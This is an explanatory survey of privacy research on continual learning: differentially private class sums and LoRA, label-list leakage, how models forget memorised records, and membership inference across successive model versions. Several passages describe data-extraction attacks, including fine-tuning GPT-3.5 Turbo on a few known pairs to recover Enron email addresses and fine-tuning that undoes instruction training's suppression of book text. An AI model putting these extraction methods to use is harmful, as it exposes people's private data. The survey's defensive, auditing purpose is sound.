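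Adding noise for privacy cut accuracy sharply, even with the optimistic count. On CIFAR-100, Desai and colleagues' method ended at 31.9% accuracy, against 58.1% without noise. On handwritten digits it ended at 47.5%, against 79.3%. Surprisingly, when they raised the ε for learning each new digit task from 0.85 to 1.30, the average accuracy lost on earlier tasks grew from 40 points to 80. They kept the ε for replay at 1.47 throughout, so the less noisy training on each new task probably overwrote more of what the model had learned from the old ones.

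### When the list of diagnoses gives a patient away

Private weights do not stop the label list from exposing a patient whose diagnosis nobody else shares. Tobaben and colleagues turn that thought experiment into a short proof. Suppose that everyone in the dataset D is labelled "Healthy" or "Type 1", and that D′ has one more patient, labelled "Type 2". The hospital takes its list of labels from the data. Let S be all releases whose list includes "Type 2". With the extra patient, a release falls in S with probability 1, and without the patient with probability 0. The definition then requires

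1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ

so δ would have to be at least 1, which is no protection. Noise in the weights makes no difference. Tobaben and colleagues found this leak in all four of the earlier methods they compared, including one that had replaced its buffer with private synthetic images. They also point out a similar trap. If the hospital released a classifier only in quarters when it had patients to train on, the release itself could reveal that somebody came. It has to publish one every quarter, even if there was nothing to train on.

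One remedy is to choose the labels privately. The hospital counts the patients with each diagnosis, adds a random whole number between −k and k, usually close to zero, and lists the diagnosis if the result is greater than k. The threshold is

k = ⌈(1/ε) · ln((e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1)δ))⌉

where the outer brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the fraction is about 4.6 million, its logarithm is 15.3, and k is 16. A diagnosis with one patient gets onto the list only if the random number is exactly 16. Working out the chances for other class sizes gives:

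| Patients with the diagnosis | Chance of being listed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 19 million |
| 12 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 27% |
| 17 | 73% |
| 20 | 98.7% |
| 25 | 99.99% |

Tobaben and colleagues show that, at these settings, any private rule must drop a class with fewer than 13 records at least 99% of the time, because removing 12 patients one at a time changes the probability of each outcome by only a limited amount at each step. If 12 patients of the HIV clinic had *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the new classifier would almost certainly have no label for it.

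The other remedy is to use a list of diagnoses that does not depend on the patients, such as the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. The hospital can move a diagnosis that isn't on the list into a broader category or leave those scans out. The size of the list matters little. In most of Tobaben and colleagues' tests, a list with 1,000 times as many labels as the dataset did about as well as one that matched it exactly.

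### Noisy class sums

The simplest of their methods makes class averages private. The hospital scales each scan's feature vector, 768 numbers from a frozen network, to length 1, then adds up the vectors for each diagnosis. It adds random noise to every number in each sum and keeps only the noisy sums. A new scan gets the diagnosis whose sum points in the most similar direction. Only the direction matters, so the hospital doesn't have to publish how many patients went into each sum, which would need its own noise.

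Scaling means that no patient can shift a sum by more than 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise on each number needs a standard deviation of about 3.7. Each sum has 768 numbers, so its noise vector has a length of about 3.7 × √768, or 103. If all the patients' vectors pointed the same way, the sum for 500 patients would have length 500, nearly five times the noise, and the sum for 20 patients would have length 20, a fifth of the noise.

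The noise badly distorts the sum for a small class. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the noisy sum for 500 patients has a similarity of about 0.98 to the true sum, while the noisy sum for 20 patients has a similarity of about 0.19. Suppose a new scan matches the rare diagnosis perfectly and the common one only halfway, with a similarity of 0.5. After the noise is added, the scan scores about 0.19 for the rare diagnosis and 0.49 for the common one, so the patient gets the wrong label. With ε = 8, the noise shrinks to a length of about 17, the scan scores 0.77 for the rare diagnosis, and the patient gets the right label.

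A public label list increases the noise because the hospital has to add fresh noise to every listed diagnosis each quarter, even those with no patients. After ten quarters, the accumulated noise vector is about three times as long as one quarter's. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 1, the method reached 78.4% accuracy when it chose its labels privately and 73.2% with a public list of 100,000 labels.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

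For each task, the second method of Tobaben and colleagues uses DP-SGD to train a new last layer and a separate set of small additions to the network. The additions amount to 0.04% of the network's weights. To classify an image, the method runs every task's version of the network and picks the class with the highest score. The table gives accuracy in per cent after ten tasks, with the list of classes fixed in advance. Neither method stores images, while joint training uses all of them at once.

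| Method | CIFAR-100, ε = 1 | CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | CIFAR-100, no noise | ImageNet-R, ε = 1 | ImageNet-R, ε = 8 | ImageNet-R, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sums | 72.8 | 78.9 | 79.0 | 13.0 | 46.2 | 56.3 |
| Additions for each task | 79.8 | 85.3 | 79.4 | 33.2 | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| Joint training | 86.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 78.2 |

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and ImageNet-R has between 41 and 334. This gap in class size probably explains much of the difference at ε = 1. ImageNet-R's drawings and graffiti also look less like the photographs the network was pre-trained on.

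The second method seems to do better on CIFAR-100 with noise than without, but this doesn't mean that privacy can be added without losing accuracy. Without noise, the separate versions were often overconfident about classes they had never seen, and the results varied by about 12 points between runs. RanPAC, which also uses a pre-trained network but adds no noise, reached 92.2% on the same images in its own tests.

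Both methods also beat the buffer of Desai and colleagues on both datasets, at ε = 1 and ε = 8. Tobaben and colleagues gave the older method the same pre-trained network, tighter accounting and the best buffer size they could find for CIFAR-100, 50 images per class. However, they trained it with settings tuned for their own method, which may have held it back. The result is still plausible, because every replay of a stored image uses part of its privacy budget, so each use needs more noise.

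Hospitals see bacterial pneumonia every quarter, whereas each class in the table appears in only one task. To test recurring classes, Tobaben and colleagues spread half of the CIFAR-100 classes over all ten tasks. The accuracy of class sums with privately chosen labels fell from 78.6% to 44.2% at ε = 1 when those classes went from mostly concentrated to evenly spread, because each task had fewer images per class to pass the threshold. With a public list of labels, accuracy stayed at 73.2%. A hospital with recurring diagnoses and a strict ε would therefore do better with a public list, despite the extra noise.

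### Keeping private updates from erasing old tasks

In *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) examined when the noise reduces accuracy. LoRA is a common way to adapt a large network with less computation. It freezes each table of weights W and trains a small correction BA, the product of two thin tables. They taught a network 20 tasks from a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. With ε = 3, it learned each new task about as well as without noise. But after 15 more tasks, its accuracy on the first five was 44.2%, compared with 51.2% without noise. In the hospital's case, the noise would mostly reduce accuracy on the diagnoses the network learned earliest.

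Part of the trouble comes from putting noise in both tables. If the noise on them is ξ_A and ξ_B, the error in the correction is

(B + ξ_B)(A + ξ_A) − BA = Bξ_A + ξ_B A + ξ_B ξ_A

The last term is noise multiplied by noise. Liu and colleagues fix A before each task and train only B, so the only error left is ξ_B A. They build half of A from the directions that earlier private updates used most, and the other half from the public pre-trained weights. Building A this way doesn't require another look at patients' records, so it adds no privacy loss. They also shrink new changes along the directions that earlier tasks relied on.

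On ImageNet-R in 20 tasks with ε = 1, training both tables gave a final accuracy of 3.3%, training only B gave 34.5%, and the full method gave 48.7%. With ε = 3, the figures were 45.8%, 64.5% and 68.1%, so the design mattered more under the stricter guarantee. The guarantee covers the whole series of models if each record belongs to only one task. It also assumes that the division into tasks is public, so the hospital would still need a private way to choose new labels if it took them from its patients.

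### Hiding whether somebody took part

*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (Chan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when a system updates after every few people instead of every quarter. Suppose a clinic updates its model after every 100 patients. If patient 57 had never come, patient 101 would have fallen into the first batch, patient 201 into the second, and so on. One absence would change every later batch, but the usual analysis of a stream assumes that only one position changes.

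Chan and colleagues make the batches random. New arrivals wait in a queue, and the system releases them in groups of between U and 2U people at times that are also partly random. One person's presence then affects at most two neighbouring groups, and the method sets its noise to cover both. The minimum size is

U ≈ constant × (1/ε_b) · ln(1/δ_b)

where ε_b and δ_b are the parts of the privacy budget spent on the queue. Halving ε_b doubles U, so stronger privacy means a longer wait before a patient's data improve the model. The guarantee covers the times of the updates as well as the models, even if earlier releases influence who arrives next.

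The guarantee does not cover the queue. The analysis assumes an attacker who sees every released model but not the records of people waiting, so an intruder in the data store could still read those records. The guarantee also applies to each visit separately, so a patient who comes four times gets a weaker guarantee of 4ε. With ε = 1, this raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to 55.

### Patients the guarantee misses

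The same problem affects quarterly updates. Tobaben et al. and Liu et al. both assume that nobody's data appear in two tasks, but people with chronic illnesses come back. Someone scanned in each of ten quarters with ε = 1 would have a total ε of up to 10 by the basic rule, and e^10 is about 22,000. The hospital could plan for this by adding more noise each quarter. For class sums, keeping the total at ε = 1 over ten quarters takes about three times as much noise in each.

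Other methods protect something smaller than a record. Google's VaultGemma, a language model trained from the start with differential privacy, protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, and one person's long medical history could span many of them. *Forget What's Sensitive, Remember What Matters* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) protects single tokens. It gives each token an ε between 1 and 10, with lower values for tokens that look sensitive because they are hard for the model to predict or appear in only a few tasks. The method scored 0.573 after six tasks, compared with 0.434 for the best method that used DP-SGD, but the comparison is uneven because the methods protect different units. By the basic rule, a clinical note of 300 tokens would have a total ε of at least 300. The sensitivity scores also come from the private text, so by the standard of Tobaben and colleagues, computing them would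 need protection too.

The guarantee also leaves out the pre-trained network. All these image results start from a network trained on millions of photographs that the researchers assume are public. If a patient's picture was in that collection, nothing in the later training protects it. Ted considers such protection impossible for data collected from the whole web, because nobody knows which text belongs to whom. The network also has to suit the new images. When Tobaben and colleagues tested class sums on a sequence that included digits, letters and clothing, accuracy was 58.5% at ε = 1 and 59.9% without noise. The noise barely reduced accuracy, which was limited mainly by the frozen network. Their other method, which adapts the network, reached 79.7% at ε = 1.

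Some systems still leave stored data outside the guarantee. *Differentially Private Federated Class-Incremental Learning for EEG Mental State Classification* (2026) describes devices that learn from their users' brain recordings and send privately trained updates to a server. The guarantee doesn't apply to the data kept on each device. The paper also reports that several methods against forgetting become impractical once noise is added for privacy.

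The value of ε matters more than the label "differentially private". At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker can find at most 2% of members when ε is 3, but up to 99.97% when ε is 8. At ε = 8 the formula alone rules out very little, and the hospital would need to audit its updates by attacking them itself to estimate the real leakage. The stated ε can also be too low. Tobaben and colleagues tuned their training settings without counting the privacy loss from tuning. They acknowledge that this is common practice even though tuning on private data can leak information. If a hospital tried 20 settings on its patients' scans, its total ε would be higher than the figure for the final run.

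## Whether a model forgets the records it was trained on

Auditors usually attack a model soon after training, but the hospital also needs to know what the same attack would find a year later, after it has deleted the first quarter's scans and trained the classifier on three more quarters of patients. If new training erases the traces of old records from the model, deleting the scans protects the first patients a little better with every update, even from people who query the model. If the traces remain, deletion mainly protects those patients from someone who breaks into the data store.

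A model that no longer classifies a record correctly may still show signs of having been trained on it. Suppose that after a year the classifier gives the scan of the man with the old rib fractures a probability of 0.40 for "no finding", while a classifier that never trained on his scan gives 0.20. Both get his scan wrong, but an attacker who knows what to expect from each kind of model could still tell them apart.

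### Planting records and repeating the attack

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting by the success of an attack. A training procedure has forgotten a record if, *k* steps after it last used the record, a given attack succeeds at no more than a chosen rate α. A step is one update on one batch of data.

To measure this, the researchers train two models on the same data but add a few planted records to the training of one. For the image classifier, they plant images that it can classify correctly only by memorising them, which brings the test closer to the worst case. They then continue training both models on the ordinary data alone and repeatedly check whether an attack can still identify which model received the planted records.

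The records are added to training in two ways. In POISON, they are in the training data from the start and are removed after a set number of steps. This resembles a hospital that trains a model with many passes over one quarter's scans and then moves on. In INJECT, the model is trained on the records at one point in the middle of a long run.

For speech and language models, the planted records are made-up secrets. The researchers rank each one against all the other secrets they could have planted, by how well the model predicts them, and calculate

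exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets / rank of the planted secret)

An exposure of 14 puts the secret in the top 1 in 16,000. A secret that the model has never seen scores about 1.

| Model | Planted records | Soon after planting | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Images, each repeated 10 times | Very high precision | About 65% precision after roughly 50,000 steps |
| Speech recogniser | Secrets, each repeated 20 times | Exposure 14.0 | 5.6 after 10,000 steps, about 2 after 50,000 |
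| Language model | Strings of random tokens, repeated 1 to 100 times | Exposure about 2 | About 1 within 10,000 steps |

All three models forgot, but at very different speeds. Repetition affected the speed most. In another test on the image classifier, precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for images planted ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps for images planted once. Models also forgot unusual records more slowly than typical ones. Model size made little difference.

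A hospital could take years to train for this many steps. If it trains on 5,000 new scans each quarter, in batches of 100 and with 20 passes over the data, it takes 1,000 steps a quarter, so 20,000 steps would take five years. The comparison is rough because Jagielski and colleagues kept training on the same kind of data, whereas a hospital's new scans may come from a different group of patients and overwrite the old traces faster. But Jagielski and colleagues also cite earlier work by Graves and colleagues, which found that continued training was too slow a way to forget on small datasets.

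### When a model never forgets

Jagielski and colleagues also built a case in which one record permanently affects the model. The *k*-means algorithm sorts data into a fixed number of groups. If the data form three clusters but the algorithm may use only two groups, it has to merge the middle cluster with one of its neighbours. A single outlying record can decide which neighbour, and later data do not reverse the choice. An attack detected the outlier with 97% accuracy. It is an open question whether anyone can exploit a similar effect in a neural network.

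In the second case, which applies to neural networks, an attacker knows every other training record and the exact order of the batches. The attacker can rerun the training with and without the target record and see which result matches the released model. In an experiment on pictures of clothing, this attack was right at least 97% of the time, even after dozens of further passes over the data. When the attacker did not know the order, the attack weakened steadily. The hospital's own engineers might be able to rerun the training this way, but a member of the public who queries the classifier could not.

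Forgetting thus seems to depend on randomness that the attacker cannot see. Jagielski and colleagues proved this for a simple task, in which gradient descent estimates the average of some data. They start one run with a step on a record *v* and another with a step on its opposite, −*v*, and then continue both on random data. After *k* more steps, the difference between the possible results, measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence, is at most

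(2α/k) · vᵀΣ⁻¹v

Here α is a setting of the measure and Σ is the covariance of the data. Doubling the number of steps halves the limit. The last factor grows with the square of the record's distance from zero, in standard deviations. With one feature, a record four standard deviations out needs 16 times as many steps as a record one standard deviation out to reach the same limit. This fits the slower forgetting of unusual images, and it suggests that the record of the man with the rib fractures would probably be forgotten slowly too. The formula assumes bell-shaped data and a very simple model, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict how long a hospital's classifier would take to forget a record.

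Later studies of language models mostly also find that traces of training data fade. *Hubble* (2025) tracked Wikipedia passages inserted 256 times into a model's training data. Memorisation rose while copies were still appearing in training, peaked after the last one and then declined. Models given the insertions early in training retained them less well than models given them late. In *Apertus* (2025), by contrast, models trained with a measure against memorisation seemed to retain books from the first 9 trillion tokens of training more strongly than books from the next 3 trillion.

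The speed of forgetting may also change as a model ages. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) had models memorise one series of random strings after another. The models forgot earlier strings as they learned new ones, but more slowly as the number of strings grew. If classifiers behave the same way, the hospital can't assume that the fortieth update will erase as much as the second.

### What happens to memorised records in continual learning

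These experiments did not use methods designed to prevent forgetting. Kozal and colleagues used such methods on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. They identified memorised images with their memorisation score and tracked those images through training on all ten tasks.

With a buffer of 500 images, accuracy on the memorised images started near 100%, dropped sharply over the next two tasks, and then declined at about the same rate as accuracy on new images. With all past images available, accuracy on the memorised images fell slowly and stayed high to the end. With Learning without Forgetting, which keeps no images, it began below accuracy on new images and dropped after each change of task, though not straight to zero. Kozal and colleagues think some trace of the memorised data remains in the network even then.

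The experiment measured whether the network still labelled the images correctly, not whether an attacker could tell that they were in the training data. The memorisation scores may also be unreliable here, because they come from ordinary training on the whole dataset. Kozal and colleagues froze networks that had trained on other tasks and fitted only a new last layer, and the resulting networks classified many of the supposedly memorised images correctly, so the network may never have needed to memorise those images.

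Their tests of which images to store are more encouraging for patients. They estimated how strongly the network had memorised an image from how late in training it began to label that image correctly for good. With 500 stored images, final accuracy was 25.9% when the buffer held the images learned earliest, 22.1% with a random selection and 17.3% with those learned latest. A hospital with a small buffer could therefore gain accuracy by leaving out unusual scans, which are the most exposed to attack. Unusual images became more useful as the buffer grew, but reserving a tenth of a 20,000-image buffer for them raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, which is within the variation between runs.

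### Preventing forgetting can preserve the trace

Under the definition of Jagielski and colleagues, a model begins to forget a record when training stops using it. This never happens to a scan in a replay buffer, because every update uses the scan again and resets *k* to zero. The classifier can forget scans that the hospital left out of the buffer, but the replayed scans keep it accurate on the same diagnoses, which may slow the forgetting.

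Penalties on weight changes don't reuse the old scans, but they keep the weights near the values learned from those scans. An infinitely strong penalty would leave the classifier unchanged, including every trace of the old scans. Freezing a feature extractor that the hospital trained on its own patients also leaves nearly all the weights unchanged. An extractor trained only on public images contains no trace of the patients.

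A moderate penalty could be more selective. The scan of the man with the fractures has little effect on the importance scores in elastic weight consolidation, so the weights that encode only his scan might change freely, while those used to recognise bacterial pneumonia change little.

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Privacy*, provide some evidence, though from email addresses rather than scans. They invented 96 users and put an email address for each into the training data of a language model that learned three writing tasks in turn. They then asked the model for each user's address in ways that did not appear in its training data, with 32 attempts per request. The table gives the share of requests that produced the complete address, and a score from 0 to 1 for how well the final model performed the three tasks.

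| Method | Addresses recovered | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 21.4% | 0.586 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 28.7% | 0.615 |
| O-LoRA | 28.0% | 0.669 |
| Replay | 59.8% | 0.694 |
| Replay, with addresses removed from the data | 0% | 0.684 |
| Replay, trained with DP-SGD | 0% | 0.072 |

O-LoRA keeps no records and limits interference by separating the weight changes for different tasks. Like elastic weight consolidation, it preserved the model's skills better than plain further training but leaked more. Replay leaked more than twice as much as either method. Removing the addresses from the data stopped the leak with little loss of performance, but a hospital can't do this if the scan itself is the sensitive content. DP-SGD also stopped the leak, but it left the model hardly able to perform the tasks.

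The results do not show how quickly a model forgets an old record. Every address appeared in all three tasks, so each model had just been trained on it again when the attack began. Because the addresses were common in the data, they would also have influenced the importance scores, unlike a single unusual scan among thousands. The attack tested whether the model would write out an address, which is harder to achieve than detecting that the address was in the training data.

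Milani (2026), in *Code Division Modulation Layers Against Forgetting and Inference in Continual Gait Identification*, ran a membership inference attack after every update. The model identified people by their walk, using a phone's motion sensors, and learned 119 people in four groups. The table gives the attack's AUC, in per cent, for the first group's recordings.

| Share of old recordings replayed | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | After task 4 |
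|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.0 |
| 10% | 57.3 | 55.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 30% | 56.0 | 55.5 | 56.5 | 54.7 |

Without replay, the trace of the training recordings did not fade over three further tasks. Replay made little difference and, if anything, lowered the attack's score slightly, perhaps because training on more data reduces overfitting. But the attack only applied a threshold to the model's confidence, which can miss the few people who are badly exposed. The scores also mix replayed recordings with the rest, so they could hide a strong effect on the replayed ones.

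### Bringing faded data back

A weak attack can make a model look more forgetful than it is. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, showed this with an attack that trains the model a little further before questioning it. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, on a private dataset, such as emails from the energy company Enron.
2. They trained it on Wikipedia articles until it no longer gave out the private data.
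3. They fine-tuned it on 30 pairs from the private dataset that the attacker was assumed to know, such as a name and the matching email address.
4. They asked it for the addresses of other people in the dataset.

The table shows how many of the targets the largest version of GPT-2 gave correctly.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| All addresses in the Enron emails | 0.11% | 35.19% |
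| Addresses outside Enron | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Places linked to people in court cases | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security numbers | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The first row overstates the recovery. Enron's addresses followed a pattern, so a model that knows the pattern can guess many from the names. The last row is better evidence, because a username gives no clue to a nine-digit number. In that row, the model recovered about 34 of 1,618 numbers after fine-tuning, compared with one before.

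Chen and colleagues also compared the network's internal representations of the private pairs at each stage. Training on Wikipedia had changed them mostly in the last layer, and the earlier layers had kept much of what they had learned. Fine-tuning on a few known pairs restored the last layer almost to its earlier state. Apparently, training on Wikipedia had impaired the model's ability to retrieve the private data more than it had erased the data.

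They then tried the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. After they fine-tuned it on ten pairs, it gave 699 of 1,000 Enron addresses correctly, while prompts designed to get around its safeguards produced none. Guessing may account for many of these correct answers too. But the same attack on Llama 2, whose developers had tried to exclude sites with a lot of personal information, produced no correct Enron addresses, which suggests that the pattern alone isn't enough to produce the addresses. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

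Data a model seems to have forgotten can also return without any action by an attacker. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned language models on text containing email addresses that each appeared only once. They saved the model at regular intervals and prompted each saved version with 25,000 snippets of web text. Some addresses that had stopped appearing in the answers reappeared later. Others appeared for the first time well after the model had trained on them, and these made up to a third of the memorised addresses in some settings.

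Borkar and colleagues found 177 email addresses that a model output only after further training. The cause was usually later text that resembled the address, such as another person's email address with the same first name. When they removed the overlapping text from the later data and trained again, only 10 of the addresses still appeared. A hospital that runs a privacy attack on its classifier and finds no leak therefore can't assume that the same attack will find none after the classifier trains on next quarter's scans.

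Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce training data it never forgot. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned three commercial-scale models on Haruki Murakami's novels alone to expand plot summaries into prose. The models then reproduced passages from other authors' books, the longest over 460 words. Fine-tuning on synthetic stories had much less effect. In a separate test with Llama 3.1 405B, the base model readily reproduced books, but the version trained to follow instructions rarely did. Fine-tuning brought most of the text back, so the instruction training had not removed it.

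Liu and colleagues' claim that models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book is much weaker. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require about 37 to rule out coincidence. Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine, but in the tests on unrelated authors, matches of 50 words or more made up only 5.6% of the text that Liu and colleagues counted as recovered.

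Nearly all this evidence comes from language models. Chen and colleagues note that earlier research on images found the opposite, that fine-tuning makes a model's original training data harder to extract. The hospital's greatest concern would be a partner that holds the weights and knows a few of the old patients, since it could fine-tune the classifier on their scans and then test other patients' scans, which a user who can only submit scans could not do.

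### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare replay, penalty and prototype methods under the same membership attack. Milani's attack comes closest, but Milani tested no penalty or prototype method. Wen and colleagues compared replay with penalties, but they used an extraction attack instead, and the addresses in their data recurred in every task.

A better experiment could split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and compare plain fine-tuning, joint training, replay, elastic weight consolidation, distillation and class averages. For each method, the researchers would train 64 models on all ten tasks in sequence, each on a random half of the images, so that every image is in the training set of about half the models. For class averages, the attack would target the model's outputs, since what the stored averages reveal is a separate question.

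The researchers should compare leakage between methods with the same final accuracy. Otherwise a method could look private only because it had forgotten the old classes. Replay would usually be more accurate at first, so the researchers could shrink its buffer until its accuracy matched the others'. They could also run each method at several settings and plot leakage against accuracy.

One test would be to run LiRA, a membership inference attack, after each task on the images from every task so far, and record the share of training images it identifies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With ten tasks, this would give ten measurements per method for the first task's images. If the share fell over time, that would mean the trace of those images fades, while a flat share would mean it persists. Attacks that compare successive versions of the model would need a separate test.

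They would also have to score the images in the replay buffer separately. With 2,000 of 50,000 training images in the buffer, an attack might identify 50% of the stored images as members and 2% of the others. The overall average of 3.9% would hide the greater exposure of people whose images are in the buffer. The buffer should be a random sample, so that stored and discarded images differ only in whether the model replays them.

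Finally, the researchers would fine-tune each finished model on a few images from the first task and repeat the attack on the rest. If the score rose again, the earlier decline would have come from the weakness of the attack rather than from the model forgetting the data.

If models forgot discarded images as quickly under replay as under plain training, while stored images stayed exposed, then deleting records would protect people from users who query the model as well as from thieves. If penalties preserved traces of old images as well as replay did at the same accuracy, deletion would give little protection against those users. With 64 models for each of six methods, the basic experiment takes 384 runs through the ten tasks. Kozal and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks for their study, so the amount of training is not a serious obstacle.

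## What successive versions of a model reveal

If the hospital deletes the first quarter's scans, it has to train the second quarter's update on new scans alone. The March and June versions of its classifier then differ only because of the HIV clinic's patients. Anyone who can query both versions, or who kept a copy of the March file, can compare the two versions for traces of those patients. Training on all the scans might hide the new patients among the old ones, but that depends largely on how many new scans there are.

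### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose the hospital publishes the average age of 990 patients, which is 50. Ten more patients join, and it publishes the average age of all 1,000, which is 50.2. Neither figure reveals much about the newcomers by itself, but together they give the newcomers' average age exactly:

(1,000 × 50.2 − 990 × 50) / 10 = 70

If only one patient had joined, the same subtraction would give that patient's age. Rounding the averages to whole years would prevent this, because both would then be 50.

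When each record contains many numbers, the subtraction also helps with membership inference. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2023) calculated how much in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Machine Learning Models*. An attacker can tell which records went into an average only if each record has far more numbers than there are records in the average, and subtraction reduces the number of records. For 100,000 records of 768 features each, ten of them new, their formulas give an attacker who sees only the final average at most about 60% accuracy in judging whether a given record is new. An attacker who has both the earlier and final averages is right more than 80% of the time. The formulas assume independent, bell-shaped features and an attacker who knows the average of the general population.

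### Early attacks on updated models

Comparing the answers of two versions of a neural network can still reveal information about the data added between them, even though its weights are not an average and so can't be subtracted as neatly. Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Updates-Leak*, trained an image classifier on 10,000 images and then updated it with a single new one. Their attacker queried both versions with the same 100 unrelated images and recorded how the probabilities changed. The attacker then built a similar classifier, updated 10,000 copies of it with one known image each, and used the resulting changes to train a network to predict the class of the added image.

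On CIFAR-10, this attack correctly identified the new image's class 96% of the time without access to the image, compared with 10% for guessing. If the hospital updated its classifier after every patient, a user might learn the latest patient's diagnosis without having anyone's scan. Larger updates gave much more protection. With 100 new images, the attack identified their most common class only 29% of the time.

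Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, recovered training text by comparing two language models. They trained one on Reddit comments and the other on the same comments plus messages from a newsgroup about Middle East politics. Then they searched for phrases to which the second model assigned a much higher probability than the first. When they started the search with the word "Turkey", the second result was "Turkey searched an American plane", a phrase that occurred six times in the newsgroup and never in the comments. The phrase was not among the top 10,000 results of a search that used only the second model.

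### Scoring a record before and after an update

Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the record, as in ordinary membership inference. The attacker computes a score for it, such as its loss, under the old model and again under the new one, and combines the two:

difference = new score − old score

ratio = (new score + c) / (old score + c)

The small constant c prevents division by a number close to zero.

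Suppose the March classifier gave the scan of the man with the old rib fractures a probability of 0.60 for "no finding", and the June classifier gives it 0.99. The loss on his scan has fallen from 0.51 to 0.01, a difference of −0.50 and a ratio of 0.02. A textbook scan that the hospital never used might go from 0.98 to 0.99, a difference of −0.01 and a ratio of 0.5. Both scans get 0.99 in June, so someone with only the June classifier could not tell them apart without shadow models.

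A simple case shows why the attack needs both formulas. Suppose the model is a single estimate *f*, and the loss for a record *x* is the squared distance between them. One training step on *x* with learning rate η moves the estimate to f − 2η(f − x). This multiplies the distance by 1 − 2η and the loss by (1 − 2η)². With η = 0.1, the loss falls to 64% of its old value for every record used this way, so the ratio identifies these records. If the loss is the plain distance, the step lowers it by η regardless of its starting value, so the difference identifies them. In experiments with real models, neither formula was always better.

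The attack needs detailed scores. Jagielski and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that an attacker who gets only a yes-or-no answer about membership from each version gains nothing from the older one. Returning only the top diagnosis would therefore make it harder for people who query a hospital's classifier to compare versions. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues similarly found that returning only the most likely next words reduced leakage. Neither measure affects a partner hospital that has both model files, because it can compute every probability itself.

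### What the comparison adds

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attack on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10, shopping records and film reviews. The original training sets had 1,000 records for the clothing pictures and 25,000 for the others, and updates ranged from 10 to 8,000 records. On the clothing pictures, the best attack on the updated model alone was right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the attack could also use the earlier version, it was right 79% of the time for an update of 10 records and 70% for an update of 320.

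They also tested an attacker who labels as members only the tenth of records with the most suspicious scores. With ten new clothing pictures, 90% of these guesses were correct, against 53% for a plain loss attack on the updated model. But half the tested records were members. If only one in ten were, the 90% would fall to 50% at the same error rates, far below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues ask for.

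An attacker who collects many versions can also try to infer which update added a record. After eight updates of 250 CIFAR-10 images each, the attack gave the right answer, including the right update, 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. This timing can be as sensitive as membership, because it may indicate roughly when a patient fell ill.

### New data alone or all the data

The experiments updated the old model by training it further, either on the new records only or on old and new records together. The table gives the percentage of accusations that were correct when the attacker accused the most suspicious tenth of records.

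| Dataset | Size of update | New data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing pictures | 10 | 90 | 78 |
| Clothing pictures | 80 | 71 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 92 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 83 | 83 |
| Shopping records | 250 | 70 | 60 |
| Shopping records | 2,000 | 54 | 63 |
| Film reviews | 10 | 83 | 58 |
| Film reviews | 80 | 70 | 67 |

For small updates, training on all the data leaked less about the new records in every case. With larger updates the advantage shrank, and on two datasets it reversed. The update size at which it reverses depends on the dataset and on how one measures the attack. By overall attack accuracy, training on all the data already leaked more on the shopping records with an update of 250.

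Two effects pull in opposite directions. Suppose the old model already fits its n₀ old records as well as it can, so that their gradients cancel out. A training step on all the data then averages over n₀ + n₁ records, but only the n₁ new ones move the model. For the averages in their theoretical analysis, Jagielski and colleagues show that this equals a step on the new records alone with a learning rate of

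η × n₁ / (n₀ + n₁)

With ten new records and 1,000 old ones, the old records reduce the step to about 1% of its size. However, engineers can use a higher learning rate when they train on everything, because training on new data alone requires a low rate to avoid forgetting. The higher rate was ten times the lower one in all four experiments. By this simple reasoning, the two methods would expose the new records equally when those records make up a tenth of all the data. This is only a rough guide, since the crossover for the shopping records came much earlier by one measure.

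The safer option for the hospital's newest patients would change over time. If it adds 5,000 scans a quarter, the new ones make up 50% of the total in the second quarter, 10% in the tenth and 2.5% in the fortieth. By the rough rule, training on all the scans would expose the newest patients more than training on only the new ones in the first two years, and less from the third year on. From that point, a hospital that deletes its scans would be giving its newest patients less protection than it could. If a small clinic added 300 scans to 5,000 old ones in the second quarter, its batch would already be below 10% of the total.

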